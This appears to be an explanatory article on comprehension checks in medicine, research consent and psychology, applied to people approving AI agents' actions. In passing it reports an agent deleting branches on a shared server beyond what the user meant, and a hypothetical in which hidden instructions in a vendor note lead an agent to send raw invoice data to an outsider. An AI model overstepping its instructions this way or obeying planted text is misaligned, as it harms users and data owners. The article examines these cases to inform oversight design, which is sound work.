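# Checking that someone has understood: teach-back, comprehension questions and verbatim repetition

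## What can go wrong between an instruction and an action, and four ways to check

In a comprehension check, a person who has received an instruction shows what they took it to mean before acting on it. Nurses use these checks with patients going home with a new medicine, and researchers use them with volunteers about to join a trial. Software designers face a similar problem whenever a program asks its user to confirm a deletion or a payment. More recently, the problem has arisen with AI systems that stop partway through a task to ask permission for the next step, because whoever answers needs to know what they are allowing.

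### Three errors

Suppose a pharmacist hands over a new medicine and says, "Take one tablet every Monday. Do not take ibuprofen while you are on this medicine." At least three things can go wrong within a week.

The patient may not receive the words correctly. In a noisy shop, a patient might hear "every Monday" as "every morning" and take seven times the intended dose. Bad handwriting, a poor phone line or inattention can cause similar errors.

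The patient may hear the words correctly but misunderstand them. This patient could write both sentences down without a mistake, but doesn't know that the Advil in the kitchen drawer is ibuprofen. On Wednesday they take some for a headache, believing they are following the pharmacist's advice.

The patient may also understand the instruction and still make a bad decision. They know that Advil is ibuprofen and remember the warning, but they take it anyway because the headache is bad and they think one dose won't matter.

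Someone who sees only the opened Advil packet can't tell whether the patient misunderstood the instruction or made a bad decision, and the two need different remedies. Even misunderstandings differ. Speaking more clearly helps a patient who misheard a word, but not one who doesn't know what ibuprofen is. Explaining brand names helps that patient, but not one who already knew them. A misunderstanding can also go unnoticed, because a patient who never takes painkillers will follow the ibuprofen rule whether or not they understood it.

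### Four responses to ask for

Before the patient leaves, the pharmacist can ask for any of four responses.

| Response | What the pharmacist asks | What the patient might answer |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Self-report | "Do you understand?" | "Yes." |
| Verbatim repetition | "Please repeat that back to me, word for word." | "Take one tablet every Monday. Do not take ibuprofen while you are on this medicine." |
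| Paraphrase | "Tell me in your own words how you'll take this and what you'll avoid." | "One pill a week, on Mondays, and I stay off ibuprofen, so no Advil." |
| Answer to a comprehension question | "It's Wednesday, you have a headache and there's Advil in the house. What do you do?" | "Leave the Advil alone and ring you to ask what I can take." |

A self-report is the person's statement that they have understood. It can be a nod, a signature under "I have read and understood the above", or a ticked box beside those words.

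Verbatim repetition means saying or writing the given words again unchanged. Paraphrasing means stating the same content in one's own words. Clinicians use paraphrasing in a procedure called teach-back, in which the patient explains what they were told and the clinician explains again anything the patient got wrong.

A comprehension question is one whose answer depends on what the text means and cannot be found by matching words. "On which day do you take the tablet?" doesn't qualify, because the patient can copy "Monday" from the instruction. The Advil question does, because Advil appears nowhere in the instruction. Consequence questions are comprehension questions about what will happen, to what or whom, and whether it can be undone. They matter especially to anyone who approves an action. The pharmacist might ask, "What could happen if you took the tablet every day by mistake, and could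 we put it right?"

The four responses differ in who can judge them. Only the patient can judge a self-report. Anyone can mark a verbatim repetition, and so can a computer that compares two strings of text. A paraphrase needs a listener who knows the content well enough to notice what is missing or wrong. A question needs somebody to write it and settle the right answer beforehand, but marking can then be easy. Even a correct answer does not rule out a bad decision, because a patient can answer the Advil question correctly and still take Advil on Wednesday.

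### AI agents and approval requests

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents by their tools, which let them run code, call other software or send messages to other agents. For example, an agent can send an email itself instead of drafting it for the user to send, as a chatbot would.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an everyday use of a Microsoft research prototype. An employee asks an agent to book a shuttle to work for the next day, and the two agree on a plan. The agent then works through the booking site in a browser while the employee watches and can step in to pick another seat. At the payment step, the agent asks the employee to enter the payment details and approve the booking. This is an approval request, in which an agent stops and asks a person,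 the approver, to allow or refuse a proposed action.

An agent can misunderstand its instructions, and a request for approval before it acts is the user's last chance to notice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

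The approver usually sees only a brief request. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, a typical request consists of a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?". Anthropic's documentation shows four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which software does the approving; and no. None of these is even a self-report of understanding in the strict sense, since a person who clicks "Yes" states a decision without claiming to have understood the request.

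All three of the pharmacist's errors have counterparts here. An approver who skims can miss a word in the command. An approver who reads every character can still fail to understand what the command will do, because requests tend to show the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 problem reports to uninformative approvals of this kind, and gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script. And an approver who knows exactly what the command will do may still let it through to get on with their work.

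Sometimes the fact that matters is missing from the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. A vendor's note containing hidden instructions then leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable. An approver could repeat this request word for word and explain it fluently, yet still be wrong about what data would be sent. The approver's misunderstanding comes from how the request was designed, and no question based only on the words on the screen would reveal it.

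### Which actions trigger a request

Products differ in which actions need approval. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code can read and search files freely but needs approval to edit them or to run most shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default it can edit files and run commands in its working folder without approval, but needs approval to edit anything outside that folder or to reach the network. Actions in connected apps can also require approval, and always do when the app's maker has labelled them destructive.

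For agents that operate a whole computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists money transfers, deletion, the handling of passwords and other credentials, permission changes, and messages to outsiders as actions that need an explicit oversight rule. All of these can do damage that is large or hard to reverse. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use those two properties to sort actions. The system first blocks whatever matches a list of forbidden actions, then allows whatever matches a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

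Many agents never ask for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval during the task in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found it much less often in a different sample of 41 popular open-source applications and developers' toolkits that connect AI models to outside tools. By default, 32 of the 41 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call. These included all 16 toolkits, partly because most toolkits offer some way to add approval but leave it to whoever builds the finished application. But 16 of the 25 finished applications had no default approval step either.

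### How often agents ask, and how often people say yes

Agents that do ask for approval ask often. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720, or about one in fourteen, would have interrupted the user under manual approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). The ratio varies with the task and the settings. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) refers to "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day.

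Anthropic reports in the same announcement that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. When the agent instead presents a written plan for the whole task, users reject the plan 39% of the time.

Most requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, so a 97% acceptance rate alone does not show carelessness. The software reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe, which has no reason to hurry, approved 713 of those 720 actions. The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can reject a plan over a matter of taste but will find little to object to in a command to run the tests.

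To test whether people are reading, someone has to insert a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked through a coding session in a test environment without knowing which part of their behaviour was being studied. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

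Anthropic published this experiment to support its decision to have software answer most prompts, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A programmer guarding real work may well check more carefully. The drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if attention wears out, but fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early on, when they had seen few prompts.

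Hossain and colleagues found a high rate of bad approvals even with little repetition. Their 80 volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests broke a rule the user had set. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the rule-breaking requests and answered 57% of the comprehension questions correctly. Another group saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a short statement of the combined effect. This group approved 24% of the rule-breaking requests and answered 82% of the comprehension questions correctly, but took twice as long and turned down a few more legitimate requests. Better understanding and better decisions went together, but these are group averages, so they don't show whether the remaining bad approvals came from people who had misunderstood or from people who had understood and approved anyway.

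Practitioners' accounts fit the experiments reasonably well. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 people who work in software and use agents about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably overstate their care in self-reports like these. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The pattern does not seem confined to programmers. Salerno and colleagues also summarise *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

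After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Designers call this approval fatigue, and it is a case of habituation, the decline in attention to any prompt that someone has seen many times. Many users respond by turning the requests off. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. The share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

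The companies have responded by automating routine approvals. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the OpenAI snapshot, the automatic reviewer cut interruptions from 720 to 3. The acceptance figures above describe manual approval, which fewer people now use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The requests that reach a person after screening are more likely to matter than before.

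Someone who clicks "Yes" by reflex will approve a dangerous request just as they approved the harmless ones before it, and the click doesn't show whether they read the request. Designers have therefore considered asking the approver for a response that is harder to give without thinking, such as a typed phrase, a short explanation or an answer about what the action will do.

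## Deciding what counts as understanding, and why a "yes" does not show it

Before marking a response right or wrong, the person checking it must decide what the respondent should be able to do. A pharmacist may be satisfied if the patient takes the tablet on Mondays and avoids Advil, but a surgeon about to open a patient's skull will want the patient to understand much more. Educational psychologists and philosophers have tried to list the abilities associated with understanding, and medical ethicists disagree about how many of them valid consent requires.

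### What a person who has understood can do

The psychologist Benjamin Bloom and a group of college examiners drew up *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), an influential list for people who write exams. It uses "comprehension" to mean a grasp of the literal message rather than complete understanding. The term covers translation, interpretation and extrapolation.

Translation means putting the message into other terms. A student might turn a technical phrase into everyday words, describe a graph in a sentence, or give an example of a general principle. In one of Bloom's sample questions, the student has to identify what a group of examiners is doing when it produces a taxonomy of educational objectives. The right answer is classifying teaching goals. Translation works part by part, so someone can translate every phrase of an instruction and still not see how the phrases fit together.

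Interpretation means seeing how the parts of a text fit together, including which points are main and which are minor. It requires some restraint, because readers easily put their own ideas into a text. A patient who can say which warnings in a six-page leaflet apply to them has interpreted it.

Extrapolation means working out what follows in circumstances the message doesn't mention. Bloom includes predicting the consequences of a course of action the message describes, and warns that such predictions are rarely certain. Extrapolation depends on the other two abilities, since working out what an instruction implies requires knowing what its parts mean and how they are related.

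When the pharmacist asks for the patient's own words, the patient has to translate, and also to interpret if the explanation was long. Consequence questions require extrapolation. To answer the Advil question, the patient has to translate "ibuprofen" into a brand name and then extrapolate a little, to a headache on a Wednesday. A right answer is therefore evidence of both abilities, while a fluent paraphrase leaves extrapolation untested. But when the patient is wrong, a paraphrase is more likely to show why. A patient who says they would take the Advil may not know what ibuprofen is, or may think one dose doesn't count.

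People can only extrapolate from something they know. The pharmacist's two sentences didn't cover what would happen if the patient took the tablet every day, so a patient who can't answer that question may have understood everything they were told. An approver who sees a command with no explanation of its effect is in the same position.

Bloom also points out that the same exercise can test comprehension in one student and only recall in another, depending on what their teachers have covered. If the pharmacist has just said "so no Advil", the Advil question tests memory, and it would be better to ask about Motrin, another brand of ibuprofen.

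In *How to Construct Achievement Tests to Assess Comprehension* (1972), the educational psychologist Richard Anderson started from Bloom's taxonomy and complained that researchers still had no clear and consistent definition of what their test questions measured. He argued that a question that reuses the text's wording, like "On which day do you take the tablet?", cannot show comprehension, because a reader can match the look or sound of the words without knowing what they mean. He recommended rewording the question so that it shares no important words with the text, or asking about a new example of the rule.

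Research on memory gives his argument some support. Royer and Cunningham (1978), in *On the Theory and Measurement of Reading Comprehension*, cite experiments in which people, after a short time, remembered the meaning of a message well but its exact wording poorly. They treat comprehension as keeping the meaning but not the wording, whereas rote memorising can keep the wording without the meaning. A patient can therefore recite a label correctly and then count out the wrong number of pills. Royer later helped develop a test based on this principle, the sentence verification technique, in which readers judge whether new sentences mean the same as ones they have read.

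Knowing the words is not always enough either. Royer and Cunningham borrow an example from the psychologists Bransford and McCarrell: "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." Most readers know every word but cannot make sense of the sentence until someone mentions a parachute. Readers need knowledge of the world to understand a text, which makes it hard to write good comprehension questions, because some readers can answer from that knowledge alone. A colleague of Royer and Cunningham gave 17 secretaries and other staff at their research centre a common reading test for children of about ten, without the passages. They averaged 33 correct answers out of 45. With four choices per question, random guessing would have produced about 11.

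Adults taking a children's test had an obvious advantage, but Royer and Cunningham cite two other studies that found a smaller effect with readers of the right age. This may not matter much to the pharmacist, since a patient who already knew to avoid Advil is as safe as one who learned it today. It matters more when the message contains something unusual. An approver who has watched an agent tidy up files a hundred times can describe what such a request normally involves and be wrong about this one. A question tests whether someone understood a particular message only if people who haven't read it would often answer incorrectly.

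Bloom's list leaves out reasons. The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes what people can do when they understand why something is so, rather than merely know it. Suppose the pharmacist explains that a patient should avoid ibuprofen because, combined with the new tablet, it can make the stomach bleed. On Hills's account, a patient who understands this can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can conclude from the danger that they should avoid ibuprofen, and can give the danger as the reason for avoiding it. They can also do this in similar cases that nobody has mentioned. For example, a patient who understands the pharmacist's reason and knows that aspirin can also make the stomach bleed will ask before taking aspirin. A patient who has learned only the rule may well take aspirin without asking, even though they will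 answer the Advil question correctly.

| What the person can do | Where it appears | A question that calls for it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Restate the message | Translation in Bloom; explaining in one's own words in Hills | "Tell me in your own words how you'll take this." |
| Pick out what matters and relate the parts | Interpretation in Bloom | "Which of these side effects would make you ring us the same day?" |
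| Work out what follows in a new case | Extrapolation in Bloom; drawing the conclusion in a similar case in Hills | "You have a headache and there's Advil in the house. What do you do?" |
| Give the reason | Supplying the explanation in Hills | "Why do you need to stay off ibuprofen?" |

Not every check needs to cover the reason, in the last row. A patient who will follow a rule for months is bound to meet cases the pharmacist didn't foresee, and needs to know the reason for the rule to handle them. Someone making a single decision about one action can often manage without knowing the reason for it, if they can work out what the action will do.

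### How much a valid "yes" requires

Much of the debate over how much understanding is enough concerns consent to medical research. Most codes of research ethics require that researchers tell volunteers a long list of things and that volunteers understand them. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), call this the standard view. One set of international guidelines lists 26 items for every study and nine more for particular kinds of study, and tells researchers to make sure the volunteer has adequately understood them.

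Many people who volunteer for medical research do not understand what they are agreeing to. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had been proven the best for their type of cancer and another 40% were unsure. In the same survey, 64% did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires understanding such facts, as the standard view holds, these patients did not give it, and a great deal of medical research ought to stop.

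The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan rejected that conclusion in a 2003 *Lancet* article. In a later version of the argument, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) objects that the standard view treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard, makes researchers wholly responsible for whether volunteers understand and, most seriously, would end many studies that are otherwise ethical.

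Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, reconstructs Sreenivasan's reasoning. One purpose of requiring understanding is to let volunteers protect their own interests. But suppose an ethics committee has approved a trial, the treatment has passed the earliest stage of testing, and the likely benefits to the volunteer alone outweigh the risks. Joining is then in the volunteer's medical interest, whether or not they understand how the risks and benefits compare. Sreenivasan infers that a competent adult who agrees freely, after a proper explanation, has given valid consent.

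Bromwich replies that hardly any trial meets these conditions. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies for research purposes that don't benefit the patient, so joining is a little riskier than ordinary care. The few studies without such additions don't help Sreenivasan either. He meant his argument to defend trials whose participants mistake research for treatment aimed at their own good, and participants in these few studies are not mistaken. Sreenivasan also couldn't extend the argument to all low-risk research, because it works only where the volunteer's interests are already safe.

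Sreenivasan also suggested that, in trials with this favourable balance, an ignorant decision to take part deserves the same treatment as an ignorant decision not to. Bromwich replies that a person who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may lose a benefit but has not had their rights violated, whereas a person who agrees out of ignorance undergoes an intrusion on their body that they never properly permitted. Checking understanding therefore matters more before a "yes" than before a "no". The same is true of software approvals for a more practical reason, since a mistaken refusal usually causes some delay, while a mistaken approval can delete a company's files.

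Bromwich accepts Sreenivasan's suspicion that the standard view conflates what researchers must say with what volunteers must understand. Millum and Bromwich use two cases to defend separating these requirements. In both, a volunteer learns that a drug has risks A and B and possibly others still unknown, understands this fully, and agrees to take it. In the first case, nobody yet knows about a further risk, C. In the second, the researcher knows about C but doesn't disclose it. The consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, even though the volunteer understands the same things in both, so the fault must lie in the withholding. No comprehension check could tell the cases apart, because the volunteer would give the same answers in both.

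On their account, researchers must disclose whatever they know, have reason to think relevant to the decision, and judge that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear. The volunteer needs to understand only that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be permitting. If a doctor asks to take blood and the patient thinks the question was about the traffic, the patient's "yes" is not consent to anything. If the patient thinks the doctor asked to charge their credit card, they have at most permitted the charge. This list omits risks and purposes because people can agree to an act without knowing them, as when someone lends a friend a car for an hour without asking why.

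Many readers will find this standard too low, and Millum and Bromwich discuss a case that shows why. Billy is about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window during the explanation and barely skims the form. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put a device in his brain, so he may understand enough for valid consent, but he probably doesn't understand the serious risks. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him seems wrong. Their explanation is that researchers have a separate duty to help people decide well, which is more demanding when the stakes are higher. They conclude that researchers should sometimes test understanding.

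The two duties suggest two pass marks for a check. A person who is wrong about what they are permitting hasn't yet agreed to it, so the action should wait. A user who approves the deletion of "old branches" believing that only their own copies will go is in the same position as the patient with the credit card. Someone who knows what will happen but is unclear about a small risk needs a better explanation, and can perhaps go ahead without fully understanding that risk. The boundary is less clear for software than for blood tests. The permanence of a deletion could count as a risk of the act or as part of the act itself, and it is safer to treat it as part of the act when the loss would be serious.

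Experts who set a standard for understanding may be unwilling to turn away people who don't meet it. Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which a panel agreed on the facts that people must understand before donating samples to a biobank. The panel members then learned that a third of potential donors had missed at least one of these facts, even after a second explanation and a retest. On several items, over 30% of the members were then unwilling to turn away people who had got the item wrong.

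*Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department* (2018) used a more practical standard. Two physicians graded patients' accounts of what staff had told them, using criteria fixed beforehand. "Poor" understanding meant a significant misunderstanding that could lead to harm, and "adequate" meant a misunderstanding that was unlikely to cause harm. A patient who forgets the name of their diagnosis but knows when to come back can pass on this scale. The scale depends on the graders' ability to foresee harm, but it directs attention to the mistakes that matter.

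Other researchers define understanding differently. Clinicians have to judge patients' understanding all the time, but the philosophical literature offers them little help, according to an article by Cox (2023) summarised in ASAHP's *Patient Understanding in Clinical Practice*. Cox finds no consensus on how to define or assess understanding, and notes that writers on consent have paid far more attention to what doctors should disclose. *Assessment Tools to Examine Illness Understanding in Patients with Advanced Cancer* (2025) reviewed 27 articles and found wide variation in the questions, the answer choices and the definition of an accurate answer. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (2026) reviewed tools for research consent and rated only three as highly valid and reliable. A figure such as "60% understood" therefore means little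 unless the reader has seen the questions.

### How well self-reports match tested understanding

Asking people whether they have understood avoids all this work, which is one reason the question is so common, but the answers are a poor guide. Coleman, an American family doctor, summarises a 2018 review by Sommer and colleagues in the lecture *We ask, "Does that make sense?" and patients say, "Yes"* (2026). The review covered 28 studies of adults in hospital. Patients knew little about their diagnoses, medicines, care plans, discharge instructions or who was looking after them, and they were bad at judging how well they understood.

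*Patient understanding of oral information* (2022) compared 98 patients' ratings of their own understanding with ratings by health professionals who had checked it. Agreement on each item, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.05 to 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when nearly everyone gives the same high rating, and the professionals may have misjudged some patients. But on most items, patients rated their understanding higher than the professionals did.

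In the national American satisfaction surveys that Coleman cites, between 92% and 97% of respondents said that their doctors or nurses always or usually explained things in a way that was easy to understand. Coleman contrasts this with a study of the whiteboards where hospital staff wrote information for 50 patients. Every board had at least one unexplained piece of jargon, and 55% of the patients had trouble with at least one such term. The surveys covered different patients, and a person can find a doctor clear in general without understanding every word on a whiteboard. Still, a hospital that relied on the surveys would have little reason to check whether patients understood its whiteboards.

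The caution that police officers in England and Wales give suspects is three sentences long. The second sentence warns that it may harm a suspect's defence if they fail to mention, when questioned, something they later rely on in court. Clare, Gudjonsson and Harari (1998) gave people the caution, asked whether they had understood it and then asked them to explain it. Far more people said they understood than could explain it correctly, and the second sentence caused particular difficulty. A suspect who misses its meaning may stay silent, believing that this carries no risk, and an officer who asks only "Do you understand?" cannot tell from a "yes" whether the suspect has understood.

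People also overrate their understanding when they have nothing at stake. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked volunteers to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, before and after writing a step-by-step explanation of how the devices worked. The ratings fell after the volunteers tried to explain, so most had probably believed their first rating when they gave it. Rozenblit and Keil called this an illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent for procedures, such as how to cook a familiar dish, perhaps because people can more easily run through the steps in their heads and notice a gap. So a patient may judge quite well whether they know how to take a tablet, but judge badly whether they know what it does. An approver often needs the second kind of knowledge, because the request names a command and the approver has to know how it works to foresee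 the result.

### Why people say yes when they have not understood

These studies do not separate people who wrongly believe they have understood from people who know they are lost and say yes anyway. Coleman argues that patients in the hospital review who seem to overestimate their understanding may only be over-reporting it.

Shame is one reason people say they understand when they don't. Coleman cites research in which people who read poorly felt ashamed of it and hid their confusion from doctors. Good conversational skills make confusion easier to hide, and doctors are poor at spotting which patients have trouble. Another reason is politeness. One patient whom Coleman quotes describes going blank when the doctor asks for questions, worrying that every question sounds silly, and not wanting to take up a busy person's time, so the patient smiles and the doctor leaves. "Does that make sense?"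 makes this especially likely, because a "yes" ends the conversation pleasantly, while a "no" can sound like a criticism of the doctor's explanation or an admission of stupidity.

Nods and murmurs of "mm-hmm" don't show understanding either, since people use them to show that they are listening. Doctors also have reasons to accept these signals. *The reality of informed consent* (2021), a systematic review, names two barriers to understanding that reinforce each other: patients' impression that they are well informed, and doctors' overconfidence in how clearly they have explained things.

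The two failures call for different remedies. Someone who is hiding confusion may admit it if the questioner is kinder, asks in private, or takes the blame for any unclear explanation. A kinder approach doesn't help someone who sincerely believes they have understood. They have to try to explain or predict something and discover that they can't. Since the questioner seldom knows which problem they are facing, asking for a demonstration is safer than asking more gently for a "yes".

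Computer users usually have nobody to be embarrassed in front of, but they have a different reason to click "I understand", which is to get on with what they were trying to do. They may be neither lying nor mistaken about what they know, because they may never have considered whether they understood.

A "no" is more reliable, because few people gain anything by pretending to be confused. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent* (2017) recommends asking readers how well they feel they understood a consent form, so that its writers can find and fix the difficult passages. This can work even if many readers overrate their understanding, because the passages some readers complain about are probably also hard for those who don't complain.

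### Whether experts can judge for themselves

Most of this evidence comes from patients and members of the public faced with unfamiliar material. A programmer might object that they know their field and can tell whether they understand a command. The objection has some merit, because experts have more of the background knowledge that a message requires and have seen enough hard cases to recognise one.

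Experts don't always judge their own understanding accurately, though. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics and then to explain them. More educated people judged themselves accurately on everyday topics but overrated their grasp of topics from their college subject. They had apparently forgotten much of the detail without noticing. A college degree is modest expertise, and people who use their knowledge every day may do better.

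According to studies that Coleman cites, doctors greatly underestimate how much jargon they use and overestimate their patients' ability to handle medical information. This comparison is less direct because judging your own clarity and other people's understanding are different skills from judging your own knowledge. But it still counts against letting the engineers who built a request decide, by reading it over, that users will understand it.

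Even a programmer who knows exactly what they do and don't know can misunderstand a particular request. They may know what a delete command does but fail to notice that this one points at the shared server. They will sincerely say yes if someone asks whether they understand the command, but they have to check where it points to answer which machine will lose files.

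## Having people repeat the words: what it catches and what it misses

Verbatim repetition takes only a few seconds and catches errors that come from mishearing or misreading the words. If a programmer overlooks the shared server's name in a delete command, for example, reading the command aloud might be enough to correct the mistake.

### When the exact characters matter

Exact repetition is the natural check for information that a small change can make wrong, such as account numbers, doses, email addresses and the names of many drugs. Changing one digit of an account number usually gives another number that looks just as plausible, and the listener can't put the number into their own words to show they have it right. Similar drug names can also be confused; for example, hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' clearances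 for this reason, and nurses repeat doctors' telephone orders. Exact wording matters less in most sentences. A patient who hears "take a tablet every Monday" instead of "take one tablet every Monday" will still do the right thing.

Repetition catches mistakes only if somebody compares it with the original. A pharmacist who has already turned to the next customer won't notice that the patient mistakenly said "every morning". Spoken numbers are easy to confuse because some sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", and saying "one five" avoids the problem. Sometimes a computer can check for errors. Card issuers calculate the last digit of a payment card number from the other digits, so a website can detect any single mistyped digit without asking the customer to type the number again.

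An accurate repetition also preserves any mistake in the original. If a doctor says 50 milligrams but means 15, the nurse will correctly repeat 50. The doctor may notice the mistake on hearing it, but the repetition doesn't show whether the nurse understood the order.

People can also repeat words they barely heard, if the words are predictable. In *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, Cherry (1953) recorded one speaker reading two different speeches, played both recordings at once and asked a listener to repeat one of them. With ordinary texts, the listener could nearly always separate the two, though it took great effort and some phrases needed 10 or 20 replays. Cherry then made speeches from 150 newspaper clichés, such as "the man in the street". These sounded natural, but their phrases had little connection to each other. The listener now produced whole clichés at a time, apparently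 after recognising only a word or two, and took them about equally from both speeches.

Routine instructions are full of standard phrases, so a patient who catches "take one" and "by mouth" can supply much of the rest from experience. It therefore makes sense to ask people to repeat only the part that nobody could guess, such as the dose and the day. An approver might repeat the recipient's address or the amount of a payment.

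### Why people can repeat what they have not understood

In another of Cherry's experiments, listeners wore headphones that played a different message to each ear. They had to repeat one message aloud, without mistakes, while it was still playing, a task psychologists now call shadowing. They found it easy. They spoke slightly behind the recording, with hardly any emphasis or emotion, and didn't realise they sounded that way. Cherry adds that a listener who has recognised every word of the repeated message "may have very little idea" of what it was about, especially if the subject was difficult.

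That remark is only an observation. Cherry was mainly interested in what people noticed in the other ear, and gives no scores for how well they understood the message they shadowed. Shadowing also leaves less time for thought than repeating a sentence after it has finished. Still, the experiment establishes that people can repeat words fluently and accurately without understanding much of the content, so a listener can't infer from fluent repetition that someone has understood.

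The exact words of a message also fade from memory faster than its meaning, as Royer and Cunningham pointed out, so memory for one is a poor test of the other. Sachs (1967), in *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*, played recorded passages to volunteers and then gave them a sentence that was either identical to one in the passage or slightly changed. In one passage, a man sent Galileo a letter about an invention. Some changes only rearranged the wording, while others made Galileo the sender. When tested immediately, people noticed both kinds of change. After hearing another 80 syllables of the passage, which took about 27 seconds, they were close to chance at noticing changes of wording but still good at noticing changes of meaning.

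This result means that a person who can't reproduce a sentence after half a minute may still have understood it perfectly well, so it would be a mistake to fail them on the wording. But when the wording matters, as with a dose, half a minute may be too long to wait, so the patient should repeat it at once and preferably write it down.

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd built fuzzy-trace theory around this split. They propose that people store two memories of a message at the same time, a verbatim memory of the words and numbers and a gist memory of its overall meaning. Since the gist does not develop out of the verbatim memory, someone can have either without the other. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation carries a 2% risk of stroke. One remembers the figure but has no idea whether 2% is high for such an operation, while the other forgets the figure but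 remembers that the operation is risky. Reyna and Brainerd argue that people mostly rely on gist when they decide, which would make the second patient better prepared to choose, even though only the first could repeat the surgeon's words.

Some of the evidence comes from reasoning puzzles. Brainerd and Kingma (1984) told children how sticks compared in length, two at a time, then asked about a pair they had to work out for themselves. Children who remembered the original comparisons were no more likely to work out the answer than children who had forgotten them. A child could solve the puzzle with a rough impression that the sticks got longer towards one end, so forgetting the details did little harm. Forgetting them would do more harm with instructions for a medicine, where a patient needs the exact number as well as the general meaning.

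According to the psychologists Long, Johns and Jonathan, most theories of text comprehension make a related distinction between a reader's memory of the explicit ideas in a text and their model of its overall meaning. The explicit ideas are not tied to particular words, so a reader who remembers only those ideas could still swap "tablets" for "pills" and sound convincing. Anyone who accepts a paraphrase that stays close to the text could therefore miss that the reader hasn't understood its overall meaning.

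### Stating a dose and counting it out

In July 2003 and July 2004, Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues recruited 395 English-speaking adults from the waiting rooms of clinics that mainly served low-income patients in Shreveport, Chicago and Jackson. They showed each patient five labelled medicine bottles and asked, "How would you take this medicine?" They published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2006.

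In Lin (2007), *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions*, three doctors who had no information about the patients judged the answers. A correct answer had to give the dose, the timing and the length of treatment. The doctors disagreed about 147 of the 1,975 answers, and five further reviewers settled these by majority vote. In total, 374 answers (19%) were wrong. American College of Physicians Foundation's *Improving Prescription Drug Container Labeling in the United States* (2007) reports that 46% of patients misunderstood at least one label.

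The researchers also gave each patient a reading test of 66 medical words. They classed literacy as low in patients who read at or below American sixth-grade level (about age 11 or 12), marginal in those at seventh- or eighth-grade level, and adequate in those above that.

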